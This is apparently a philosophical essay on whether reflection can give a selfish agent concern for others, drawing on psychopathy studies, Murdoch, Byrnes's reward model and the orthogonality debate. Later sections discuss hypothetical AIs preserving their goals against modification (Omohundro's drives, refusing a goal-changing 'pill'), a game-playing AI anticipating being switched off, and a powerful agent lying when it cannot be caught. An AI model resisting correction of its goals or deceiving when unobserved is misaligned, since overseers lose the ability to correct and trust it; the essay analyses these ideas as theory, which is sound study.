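Kate at least knew that she wanted a career, but people sometimes set out to value something before they can see what is good about it. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard calls this aspiration and contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which a person acquires skills, habits or beliefs that serve the values she already has. The swindler took up meditation to sleep better, so his ten years of practice look like self-cultivation. A student is an aspirant if she takes a music course because she suspects there is more in classical music than she can hear.

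In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard says that such a student is moved by her awareness that her appreciation of music is defective and by a felt need to improve it. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value that she will grasp properly only later. Callard denies that these are internal reasons in Williams's sense, because the student is trying to acquire a value she doesn't have rather than satisfy the ones she has now.

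A sceptic will say that the student goes to concerts because of motives she already has. Perhaps she likes music a little, admires her teacher, or wants to be a cultivated person. Williams could probably derive a reason to attend from one of these. Callard can reply that such motives don't fully explain what the student is doing. A weak liking for music explains why she occasionally listens to it, but not why she is bothered that she doesn't like it more. The sceptic will then call her dissatisfaction a meta-preference, and say that she already has that too.

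Whoever is right about the student, she needs some sense that she is missing something and that the fault lies in her rather than in the music. The swindler might at least recognize that he is missing something. At a funeral, he could notice that the other mourners feel something he doesn't, just as a tone-deaf man at a concert can see that the audience is enjoying itself. He might be curious enough to try to acquire the feeling, or he might conclude that affection is a burden and that he is lucky to be without it.

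*Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation* (Denham, 2011) quotes a man who had roughly this experience. Dan, the subject of a case study by the psychologist Elton McNeil, went to his best friend's funeral as a schoolboy and realised that he felt nothing while everyone else cried. When he thought about it more that night, he decided that he wouldn't miss his parents either and that he didn't need any of these people, and he went to sleep. This is one man's recollection and can't show what others would do. Still, Dan noticed the difference, and reflecting on it gave him no wish to change.

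### The mother-in-law

Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher, thought that seeing other people accurately could itself move us to treat them well. In her best-known example, a mother-in-law believes her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law common and undignified, but behaves so politely that nobody else could tell. Then she suspects she is being snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as unaffected and vivacious.

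Denham, who defends a version of Murdoch's view, compares this kind of seeing to recognising what a picture shows. Some people with brain damage can see the lines and colours in a painting but not the bowl of fruit. They could learn to say "bowl of fruit" by consulting an enormous book of rules about shapes, but they still wouldn't see one. Denham thinks moral judgement is similar. A child who has learned that it is naughty to make the baby cry may only be applying a rule. An adult who sees that a remark was cruel is usually responding to the hurt it caused, and this response includes some motive to act.

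If Denham is right, the mother-in-law's change of heart is hard to fit into Hume's account. She sees a different pattern in the same behaviour and wants to treat her daughter-in-law differently as a result, but she hasn't discovered a new fact about how the young woman behaves or a better means to any end.

But Murdoch's mother-in-law may already have wanted to be fair, since it is hard to see why else she would have looked again. Her manners were already perfect, so looking again could not have improved her reputation. She must have minded being jealous, or loved her son, or thought that the young woman deserved better. If so, looking again helped her act on a value she already had. Murdoch might answer that the wish to be fair isn't separate from the attention, because she recommends a "just and loving" attention and not merely close observation.

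That answer makes Murdoch's view more plausible for ordinary people, but it doesn't help the swindler. He observes his neighbour closely. He knows that she is lonely, which of her late husband's jokes she likes to hear, and how her voice changes when she starts to doubt an investment. If this counts as seeing her accurately, then seeing someone accurately doesn't ensure good conduct. If it doesn't count, because he isn't looking at her with love, then he can't follow Murdoch's advice until he feels some love for her.

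Denham seems to accept this limit, saying that the ability to directly recognise moral qualities depends on a natural tendency to respond to other people. Denham also quotes a passage in which Kant, despite his confidence in reason, describes moral feeling and love of one's neighbour as natural dispositions. Kant says that nobody could have a duty to acquire them and that everyone already has them. If he is right, no human being is like the swindler, but if a few people lack these dispositions, the attention that Murdoch recommends may not work for them.

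### Would a more intelligent agent see it?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that we can't count on even a much more intelligent agent to discover moral truths that the swindler has missed and change its values accordingly. According to his orthogonality thesis, nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal. His standard example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

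Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a simple argument for this. If aliens offered to pay us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. The questions would be purely factual, such as which plan would produce the most. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer the same questions equally well without being paid. The argument also applies to the swindler, who needs only the reasoning an honest man could do if a kidnapper forced him to cheat the old woman.

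Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less capable, and goals too complicated for the agent to keep track of. He also says his claim is about which agents could exist, not how an agent's goals might develop. So his thesis implies that a brilliant and ruthless agent is possible, but not that every ruthless agent would stay ruthless if it reflected.

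Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. They doubt that it holds for general intelligence of the human kind. An adult who plays chess with a small child may realise that winning isn't the point, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a superintelligent agent from questioning its goals in a similar way, and they consider four possibilities:

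1. The agent is unable to reflect on its goals.
2. It is able to reflect on them but wouldn't do so.
3. It would reflect on them but never revise them.
4. It would reflect on them and revise them, but still not act on the revised goals.

They find all four implausible, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent agent would be able to think about its goals, since people can. He also agrees that an AI couldn't adopt a new goal and then fail to act on it, since an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks it is an open question how often such an agent would reflect on its final goals, and that the answer may depend on its design.

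He disagrees with Müller and Cannon mainly about whether the agent would revise its goals. To decide whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, the agent needs a standard of comparison. Until it has changed its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips, so the agent will nearly always keep its goal.

Häggström does allow exceptions. He imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the paperclip maximiser changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. In return, the AI promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser agrees because it expects the deal to result in more paperclips. Like Kate, it adopts a new final goal because doing so serves an old one.

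The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent agent couldn't simply see that some goals are worthier than paperclips. Häggström answered that if an agent switched for this reason, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. He admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is the point in dispute.

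Müller and Cannon cite evidence that humans revise their goals. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some possible intelligent agents don't. People also have many goals, and Müller and Cannon note that we often reflect on one because it conflicts with another. The paperclip maximiser has no other goal that would give it a reason to criticise its interest in paperclips. The swindler has several goals, but none of them gives him an objection to swindling as such.

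Dung suggests in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that people may not revise their final goals either, if those goals are basic drives such as those for food and oxygen. But Kate wants to be a surgeon for its own sake, which makes it a final goal in the usual sense, so the suggestion works only if "final goal" is defined more narrowly than usual.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

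Müller and Cannon illustrate their argument with an imaginary superhuman program for the board game Go. People who fear such a program assume it could realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, but they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. Häggström replies that considering a thought is different from concluding that it is true. The program could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would lead it to conclude that it isn't. If "more important" means more important for the program's own goal, its intelligence should also lead it to reject the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go.

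His reply fails if some things are more important than others regardless of what anyone wants. Moral realism holds that there are such objective moral truths. Häggström points out that realism alone wouldn't change the agent, because the agent would also have to be able to discover these truths, and discovering them would have to motivate it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but doesn't rule it out.

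Even the full combination wouldn't guarantee kindness as most people understand it. Häggström recalls Bostrom's argument that if morality were only about maximising pleasure, a superintelligent agent would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible, including human beings, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

The step from discovering the truth to being moved by it is especially doubtful. Suppose the swindler finds a flawless proof that he ought to return the savings. Some philosophers think he could understand every line and remain as indifferent as he would be to a proof about prime numbers. Moral internalists think that anyone who sincerely judged that he ought to return the money would be at least somewhat motivated to do so. On some views that reject moral realism, what he ought to do depends on what he would want after ideal reflection, so there might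 be no such proof, and reflection might only make him swindle more consistently.

Moral internalism looks like the view that would help him, and it has considerable support. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 per cent towards the opposite view. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the proportion who accept both realism and internalism may be well below 41 per cent.

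Dung argues, however, that even a strong form of internalism wouldn't make a superintelligent agent moral, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor might write excellent papers on honesty and feel no inclination to be honest. Internalists can accept this and say that she doesn't sincerely judge that she ought to be honest, or that she uses "ought" without its full meaning. Similarly, they can accept that a superintelligent agent could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. They would deny only that it had made a sincere moral judgement, which, Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

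Dung also discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning and general learning may depend on each other, which Railton bases partly on evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, an AI that learned to respond well to evidence would tend to become responsive to what matters morally too, and removing this responsiveness would damage its other abilities. Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligent agent must turn out this way. Dung replies that answering moral questions correctly is an ability, whereas wanting to act on the answers is a goal. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligent agent could have this ability and still want only to make paperclips.

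This is a good reply if Railton means only that intelligent agents will have moral knowledge. It is weaker if he means that an agent has to care about people to learn about them. Dung accepts that the orthogonality thesis would be in trouble if an agent needed particular final goals to acquire certain abilities. Successful con artists are some evidence against such a requirement, because they understand people whose welfare they ignore. But con artists were once children, and may have had ordinary affections while learning what other people are like. So they don't show that someone could learn as much without ever having had a social motive.

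Moral discovery could still change one kind of agent with no social motives. A man might be indifferent to other people's welfare and opinions but have always wanted to do whatever is right, as someone might want to know whatever is true. He resembles the agent that Häggström described to Lindenfors, which makes paperclips only until it finds a worthier goal. If this man found the proof, he would make the two-hour drive to return the savings even though nobody would know. If the proof also convinced him that other people's welfare is in itself a reason to act, he would meet the standard of concern for others without feeling sympathy. The swindler has no wish to do whatever is right, so he could accept the proof and keep the money.

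## What reflection does in learning and planning agents

If the swindler can keep the money even after accepting a proof that he ought to return it, something other than the proof must determine whether a person acts. To explain what does, Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learning system, which learns from signals marking things as good or bad, and he thinks reflection runs on the same signals as everything else. He argues for this hypothesis from neuroscience, from how learning algorithms work and from everyday experience, but it relies partly on groups of brain cells that nobody has yet identified. It is still definite enough to work through with numbers.

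### How a thought comes to seem good

According to *Valence & Normativity*, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a valence, a single positive or negative number. For example, a man lying in bed thinks, "I'm going to get up." If that thought has positive valence, it stays in his head and he probably gets up. If it has negative valence, another thought replaces it, most likely one about staying in bed. He can predict what would happen equally well in either case, so his knowledge doesn't determine what he does.

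An innate drive sometimes sets the valence of a thought directly. When a hungry woman bites into a sandwich, for example, whatever she is thinking about at that moment registers as good. Otherwise, the brain guesses a thought's valence from the valences of similar thoughts in the past. These guesses spread from one thing to another, so opening Twitter becomes appealing if it has often led to seeing a "like".

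Valence also spreads between thoughts when nothing outside has changed, so thinking alone can alter what a person likes. Byrnes describes someone who has made a New Year's resolution to go to the gym. He finds the idea of keeping the resolution pleasant and the idea of the cold, noisy gym unpleasant, and each idea brings the other to mind. After he has switched between them enough times, the resolution seems slightly less attractive and the noise slightly less bad, even though he has learned nothing new about the gym.

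On this model, reflection can change desires but can't create valence from nothing, because all valence ultimately comes from innate drives. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. His examples are world peace and a nap. People can therefore acquire new fundamental values, as the pianist did, but each one has to start from a reward.

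### Thinking it over

Byrnes accepts the distinction people draw between snap reactions and considered judgements, but he thinks both come from the same kind of process. Someone who thinks a plan over has more thoughts about it, each with its own snap valence.

He describes moral reasoning in the same way. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to report a colleague for stealing. She pictures the people the theft hurt and finds that it bothers her. She tells herself not to rush, and likes the idea of being careful. She wonders what her friends would think if they could read her mind. Some of these preferences conflict, so she thinks further, and one may grow stronger relative to another. Meanwhile, her brain keeps updating what she believes and what she wants.

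Byrnes thinks an argument can move someone only if it appeals to something that already has valence for them. He imagines telling someone that it is important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops, because otherwise the number would be odd, and that would be bad. The listener understands this but has no reason to care. Most people respond better to the argument that a principle would bring justice to the oppressed, because they already find that idea appealing. Byrnes thinks the appeal almost certainly comes from innate social drives. The swindler would understand an argument about his neighbour's poverty but, like the listener in the belt loop example, would have no reason to care.

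Korsgaard could object that this assumes Hume's conclusion without supporting it. The capacity to respond to reasons that she describes could appear in the model only as a liking for doing what one has reason to do, and Byrnes would trace that liking to innate drives too. The objection is fair, because Byrnes hasn't measured where every motive comes from. Someone who thinks reason alone can motivate people will reject the model at this point.

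### Two agents and a stranger

Suppose two agents each choose between two actions. Action A yields 10 units of something useful and harms a stranger, while action B yields 6 units and harms no one. Agent 1's reward function counts only units. Agent 2's also counts units, but subtracts 5 whenever the agent recognises that it is harming someone. At first, neither agent has thought about the stranger, so both score A at 10 and B at 6, and choose A.

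Then they reflect by imagining what A would do to the stranger. Agent 2 subtracts 5 from its score for A, which leaves 5, and switches to B. Agent 1 imagines the harm just as accurately, but its reward function doesn't respond to harm, so A still scores 10.

Agent 1 may still change its behaviour if harming people has bad consequences for Agent 1. Suppose the stranger's brother will retaliate, and Agent 1 will lose 7 units as a result. When Agent 1 thinks ahead, it scores A at 3 and chooses B. If the brother moves abroad and can no longer retaliate, Agent 1 returns to A, while Agent 2 still chooses B.

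| Situation (B always scores 6) | Agent 1's score for A | Agent 2's score for A |
|---|---|---|
| Before reflection | 10 | 10 |
| After imagining the harm | 10 | 5 |
| After imagining the harm, with certain retaliation | 3 | −2 |
| After imagining the harm, once retaliation is impossible | 10 | 5 |

The two agents behave equally well while the brother is nearby, so an observer has to remove the threat to tell them apart. Reflection changed both agents' behaviour but neither reward function. Agent 2's reward function already subtracted 5 for recognised harm, and reflection made the agent recognise the harm. With practice, it may come to dislike the idea of hurting strangers, which would be a new learned value that grew from a penalty it already had.

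The size of the penalty also matters, because a selfish agent that thinks carefully may behave better than a mildly sympathetic one. If Agent 2 lost only 3 for harming someone, it would imagine the harm, dislike it, and still choose A with a score of 7. Agent 1 would choose B whenever it thought the chance of retaliation was above four in seven, or about 57 per cent.

### An agent that would rather not look

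Agent 2 changes its mind because imagining harm is enough to trigger its penalty. Many artificial agents have no such response to their own thoughts, and Byrnes uses spiders to explain why human brains might have one. Evolution could build a detector for the sight of a large spider, but not one that directly detects a spider out of sight. If only the sight were unpleasant, a person could feel better by closing his eyes with the spider still beside him. Byrnes proposes that the brain generalises before it issues the reward signal, so that believing a spider is near also feels bad. He thinks sympathy works this way, which would explain why people are upset about a friend suffering in another country.

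But this gives Agent 2 a motive not to reflect. Each time it thinks about the stranger, it gets a score of 6 when it expected 10. If it learns from this, thinking about strangers will itself come to have a negative valence.

Byrnes expects the same thing in people. Seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and helping is only one way to stop the unpleasantness. A person can also look away, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter, or persuade himself that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He thinks this is partly because people enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, since others admire compassion. He also suggests that anxiety pulls their attention back, and that love and a general interest in other people may help.

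Skill at controlling attention would make looking away easier, so a lot depends on whether an agent wants to be the kind that looks.

### Wanting to want something

Wanting something mainly makes an agent more likely to get it. Agent 1 can work out that wanting units leads to units, so it wants to keep wanting them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that an agent without Approval Reward forms meta-preferences (preferences about its own desires) this way by default, so they merely repeat the desires it already has.

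A desire could also have effects without the agent acting on it. Other people might detect the desire and treat the agent differently, or the reward function might respond to what the agent is thinking. Byrnes proposes that Approval Reward makes the human reward function respond to thoughts. For example, a boy imagines how he would look to the people he admires and immediately feels a little proud or ashamed, although they can't see inside his head. On this account, the desires he endorses are roughly those that would impress his friends and idols if they could read his mind.

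This explains why Byrnes thinks reflection affects some agents much more than others. Ordinary people often have urges that conflict with the desires they endorse, like the smoker who wants to quit. Reflection lets them plan against those urges, and this sometimes greatly changes how they live. He expects an AI with something like Approval Reward to change as much or more, since it would probably have more ways to modify itself. He expects an AI without Approval Reward to have mainly desires about the outside world, and says that reflection "shouldn't lead to any change more interesting than pursuing its existing desires more effectively". He is describing AIs that learn from a reward function, not ones that learn mainly by imitating human writing.

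Large changes needn't be improvements. What people take pride in depends on whom they admire, and Byrnes gives the example of a mafioso who is proud of his "immorality". He may think hard about what his fellow criminals respect, much as other people think about what is right. One commenter on Byrnes's essay reports deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional type they chose. The commenter, who had been "pathologically selfless", began to take pride in acts that benefited themselves, and the deaths of loved ones stopped affecting them much. This is one anonymous self-report, but it fits the model, in which nothing makes reflection favour kindness.

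It is also unclear whether pride would keep someone honest if nobody could ever find out. Byrnes considers both sides in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, which suggests that an agent too powerful to be caught might lie freely. But he worries about being caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, while openly disagreeing with people hardly bothers him, even if it annoys them. He concludes that he mainly cares about being an honest person. He thinks such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only in certain kinds of agent. His evidence is introspection, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most.

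### Why an agent would keep its goals

Suppose someone offers Agent 1 a pill that would turn it into Agent 2. Agent 1 expects to face the choice between A and B another hundred times, with no risk of retaliation. If it refuses the pill, it will choose A every time and collect 1,000 units. If it takes the pill, it will choose B every time and collect 600. It cares only about units, so it refuses.

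Agent 2 would also refuse a pill that turned it into Agent 1. Without the pill, it expects to choose B a hundred times, for a score of 600. After the pill it would choose A, which it now values at only 5 because of the harm, so the total would be 500. Like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, each agent judges the change by the goal it has now, regardless of which goal is better.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro gave a general argument for why he expected most advanced AIs to protect their goals. He imagined an arsonist altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. Its future self would then destroy the books it now wants to preserve, so the alteration would be a disaster by its present goal.

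Everitt, Filan, Daswani and colleagues (2016) gave the argument a mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. (A utility function gives each possible outcome a score.) They showed that whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates the future, and they compared three designs. Each would respond differently if it were in Agent 2's place and someone offered it the pill:

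- A "hedonistic" agent scores future events by whatever goal it will have at the time. After the pill, A will score 10, so it expects 1,000 and takes the pill. It would be even happier to adopt a goal that anything at all would satisfy.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present goal, but doesn't foresee that the pill will change its later choices. It expects 600 either way, so it has no reason to avoid the pill.
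- A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present goal and does foresee the change in its choices. It compares 600 with 500 and refuses.

They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only in a realistic agent. "Harmless" here means that the agent keeps pursuing its original goal, which does not protect the stranger if the agent is Agent 1.

The proof is about an idealised agent that has a definite utility function and always chooses whatever scores best given its beliefs. It also assumes that the world responds only to the agent's outward actions, not to the changes it makes inside itself.

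People don't fit this description well. Many are glad that their goals have changed since they were young, and hope to keep growing. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward. If a woman's friends admire people who grow and change, she will want to change too, and pride in itself gives her no reason to keep her present desires. He adds some qualifications, such as that wanting to impress a particular person next year gives her a reason to remain someone who will try to impress them.

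### When other people can see the goal

If others can see what an agent wants and treat it accordingly, even a selfish agent may have a reason to change what it wants. Omohundro's example is an agent that makes itself want revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and then shows its enemies this change. They leave it alone because they know it would retaliate.

Agent 1 could become kinder in the same way. Suppose it depends on traders who can read its code and who refuse to deal with any agent that doesn't mind harming people. Over its hundred choices, it would lose 500 units because of their refusal and end up with 500, but it would end up with 600 if it took the pill and became Agent 2. It therefore takes the pill for purely selfish reasons. If the traders later leave, it could go back to being Agent 1, but it refuses because, by its new goal, going back would score 500 and staying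 as it is would score 600. Agent 1 had no social motives, but its reasoning led it to adopt one that lasts even when it brings no selfish benefit.

This is the clearest way reflection could give such an agent concern for others. Byrnes agrees that the possibility of others reading an agent's mind might in principle get around many arguments for expecting ruthless AIs, but says it has its own problems and sets it aside. People also give away some of their intentions, so the swindler may have a similar incentive if his neighbours are good judges of character. But he lacks the pill, because he can't start caring about people just by deciding to.

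### Values that outlast their reward

So far, Agent 1 has worked out the consequences of A each time. Suppose instead that years of retaliation have taught it to associate harming strangers with a loss of 7, and it no longer thinks about why. When the brother moves abroad, it still scores A at 3 and chooses B. Since it never tries A, it never discovers that A is now safe, and its aversion could last indefinitely.

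However, Agent 1 might stop avoiding A after one mistake. Suppose it does A by accident, nobody retaliates, and it moves its estimate of the loss halfway to the true value, from 7 to 3.5. A now scores 6.5, so Agent 1 will choose it on purpose next time. Byrnes thinks learning generally works like this, with the agent soon unlearning any desire that doesn't match a persistent pattern in the reward function.

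Reflection could end Agent 1's aversion to A even faster. If the agent asks itself why it avoids A, it may realise that the brother has gone. Someone who behaves decently out of habit might likewise behave worse after examining the habit.

An agent with enough foresight might try to prevent this. If it has come to dislike harming strangers for its own sake, it has a reason to protect that dislike, perhaps by never trying A. Byrnes argues that such an agent would want to preserve its current desires, but not necessarily the reward function that produced them. Still, a leftover aversion isn't concern for others, and he suggests that merely stopping this kind of learning leads to phobias and risk aversion, not niceness. Agent 1 might dread hurting a stranger and still ignore one whom somebody else had hurt.

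### Conflicting desires and uncertain goals

Byrnes tentatively thinks that an agent that wants both X and Y is unlikely to erase one of those desires on reflection if it gets less and less out of each additional amount of X or Y. Conflict between the desires might still seem to make its goals unstable, because it could get more X if it stopped wanting Y. But suppose the agent has ten hours to divide, and its score is the number of hours spent on X multiplied by the number spent on Y. Five hours on each gives 25, while nine hours on one and one on the other gives 9. If it erased its desire for Y, it would spend all ten hours on X, which scores 0 by its present standard, so it has a reason to keep both desires.

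This works only if one standard covers both desires. The swindler had no such standard while he alternated between wanting excitement and wanting a quiet life. In a reckless year he might have sold the cottage where he hoped to retire, and in a cautious year he might have moved far from his old accomplices. The stronger desire on the day he sat down to think could have won. But he couldn't have come to care about anyone this way, because none of his desires concerned other people.

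An agent may also be unsure what its goal is. For example, a man has to spend his late aunt's money as she would have wished, but he doesn't know whether she preferred libraries or lifeboats. When he reads her letters and changes his plans, he welcomes the change because he wants to follow her wishes. But he would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about them. Designers could give an AI a similar goal by having it treat what it ought to pursue as something to find out. It might then revise its plans a great deal while its deepest goal stayed the same.

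An agent that reflects to learn what it values becomes kinder only if what it is trying to learn concerns other people. A swindler may be unsure whether he prefers money or excitement, and reflection could tell him, but it can't reveal a concern for his neighbour that he doesn't have.

### When concepts break down

According to Byrnes, even an agent without Approval Reward could learn something that makes the concepts its goals depend on stop working. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes quotes the researcher Wei Dai, who doubts that losing one's faith in God is a severe example. Someone who loses faith still believes in himself, other people and ordinary objects, so most of his goals still make sense. Coming to see the world as only microscopic particles would be much more disruptive. Byrnes thinks careful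 philosophical thinking could cause a severe crisis even if nothing in the outside world changed.

The swindler might face this problem after his ten years of meditation. He has always cared about his own future comfort, but suppose he becomes convinced that there is no lasting self to enjoy it. He may decide that "my comfort" means the comfort of a connected series of experiences, and carry on as before. He may stop caring about the future. Or he may conclude that his neighbour's comfort matters as much as his own, since the boundary between them was never real. He can't choose between these responses by trying to preserve his old goal, because he no longer knows what preserving it would involve.

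This leaves more room for a change in values than the argument about pills suggests. In Byrnes's model, the idea of comfort already has positive valence for the swindler, and some of that valence might spread to the idea of his neighbour's comfort once he stops separating the two. But her comfort never produces any reward in him, so he would probably unlearn the new desire for her comfort unless he valued that desire enough to protect it.

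A kind agent such as Agent 2 has a related problem, because it has to learn what counts as harm from labelled examples. Byrnes worries that if the agent keeps learning from new labels, changes in the world may eventually make those labels unreliable. If it stops learning from labels, its old idea of harm may no longer fit what it knows. He finds both outcomes unacceptable, but says people face the same dilemma.

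### Whether social values need special drives

Everything about Agent 1 follows from its reward function having no social term. But an agent might not need one if ordinary rewards could teach it to care about others for their own sake.

Researchers disagree about how much of human morality people inherit. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms that lets people learn the rules around them, follow those rules and punish anyone who breaks them. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the theory that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for rules. She thinks people follow and enforce rules using general learning processes, which they share with other animals, together with mechanisms that they develop as children by interacting with others.

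Heyes's view conflicts less with Byrnes's than it may seem. Approval Reward, as Byrnes describes it, responds to how other people feel about us and contains no rules. Someone could agree with Heyes that children learn norms from their culture and still think they learn them so readily because approval is innately pleasant.

A more direct challenge to Byrnes is that kindness may not require innate social rewards. Small children depend on other people for food and comfort, so they benefit from keeping those people happy. They may learn to like being nice because it leads to good things, and go on liking it as adults.

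Byrnes replies that people drop other childhood habits as soon as their circumstances change. He didn't drive as a child, when it was illegal and dangerous, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. If kindness were only a habit people kept because it benefited them, they should drop it just as easily when the benefit stopped. Defenders of the learning view can answer that the benefit rarely stops, since people nearly everywhere respond well to kindness. But this explains only why people are kind while it benefits them, just as Agent 1 behaved well while the brother was nearby.

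A better answer is that people come to see some useful habits as moral rules, and then keep them even when they aren't useful. Byrnes objects that most useful habits never become moral rules. Using a bookmark or wearing comfortable shoes is usually sensible, but nobody feels guilty about not doing it. The usual response is that parents teach children to see hitting, but not bookmarks, in moral terms. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the teaching works. Byrnes would say it works because children want to be people others approve of.

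Byrnes also points out that people who grow up in the same culture differ in how much they care about status, and takes this as a sign of innate differences in drives. This evidence is suggestive, but people from one culture can have had very different families, friends and experiences. Byrnes has a good argument that ordinary rewards alone produce a fragile kind of kindness, but he hasn't shown that Approval Reward is what makes human kindness sturdier.

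Even if the learning view is right, the swindler would need more than reflection. He might have come to care about people if he had grown up differently, and perhaps he still could after years among people who treated him well. But he would learn to care from his experiences with them, which he couldn't get by thinking alone in his room.

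## Evidence from people with reduced social emotion

Nobody can remove a person's social drives and then ask them to reflect. The closest real cases are people who lost some of their feeling for others through a brain injury and people with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, shallow emotions and a lack of guilt.

Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist, gave psychopathy its modern meaning in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* lists the features he thought central: extreme self-centredness, deceitfulness, an inability to love others, and a lack of remorse or shame. The paper estimates that about 1 per cent of people have psychopathy. Psychopaths commit far more than their share of crimes, so researchers often look for them in prisons.

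### What a psychopathy score measures

Researchers usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), designed by the psychologist Robert Hare. A trained interviewer, usually with access to the person's records, scores each of 20 characteristics 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30, though some researchers set it lower. Some items, such as callousness and superficial charm, concern how a person feels about and treats others. Others concern an impulsive, irresponsible and often criminal way of life.

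Someone could in principle reach the cut-off of 30 by scoring 2 points on each of fifteen items, with nothing for lack of empathy or lack of remorse. A high score therefore doesn't show that social motives are missing. The traits also come in degrees. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, assessed 67 people on probation or parole. On the interpersonal and emotional items, the group with the lowest total scores averaged 4.5 points and the group with the highest averaged 12.4. Even the low scorers had some of these traits, and an average of 12.4 doesn't show how much concern for others the high scorers had left. Psychiatrists use a more careful label for children with similar traits, "limited prosocial emotions" (*The anatomy of empathy*).

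High scorers also differ from the swindler in that many of them are bad at looking after their own interests. In an experiment by Blair and colleagues (2004), participants saw one number at a time and chose whether to press the space bar. Pressing won points for four of the numbers and lost points for the other four, up to 2,000 at a time. Participants with psychopathy learned to press for the winning numbers as well as the other participants did. But they kept pressing for the losing numbers more often than the others, and large losses deterred them no more than small ones.

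So there is a second possible explanation for their bad behaviour. A version of Agent 1 that learned badly from losses would have kept harming the stranger despite the brother's retaliation. The swindler is patient enough to meditate for ten years, but according to Shane and Groat, the average imprisoned psychopath has five convictions for serious crimes by the age of 40. If such a man took up meditation and got no kinder, the reason might be that he quit after a week.

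Montello (2011), in *Rational Requirements for Moral Motivation*, argues from such evidence that emotional deficits alone don't explain psychopathy. She points to problems with language, attention and impulse control, and concludes that psychopaths don't meet some of the rational requirements for being moved by moral judgements. Korsgaard could then reply that a man with psychopathy ignores his victims partly because his rationality is impaired. That reply is fair for many actual offenders, but not for the swindler.

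### Knowing that something is wrong

If high scorers hurt people because they don't realise it is wrong, reflection might help by supplying the missing knowledge, but if they already know, they need something else.

Early studies suggested that people with psychopathy don't fully understand the difference between breaking a convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, and committing a moral wrong, such as hitting the waiter. Most people distinguish the two, but in experiments by Blair in the 1990s, adults with psychopathy tended to treat both as equally forbidden. However, a prisoner who hopes for parole might call everything forbidden to be safe, and Blair had used stories written for children. Juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits made the opposite mistake, judging most things permissible, and it isn't obvious why a lack of emotion would cause that.

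Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) changed the task to get around this. They told offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and half only broke conventions, so they couldn't just call everything wrong. Total psychopathy scores then didn't predict worse performance. *Psychopaths and blame* objects that the hint made the task easier, and that a clever person can sort such a list by remembering how other people use the words. Intelligence did explain 54 per cent of the variation in the answers. Participants who scored high on the emotional items, as opposed to the whole test, also did somewhat worse.

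The objection seems fair. Some offenders may sort the list by rule, like Denham's viewers who can't see the bowl of fruit. They would know which acts other people condemn and could apply that knowledge reliably without the acts bothering them.

The best-known evidence that high scorers know right from wrong is a Dutch study, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010). It compared 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas in which harming someone would bring a benefit. Some harms were impersonal, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. Others were personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and the groups did not differ significantly.

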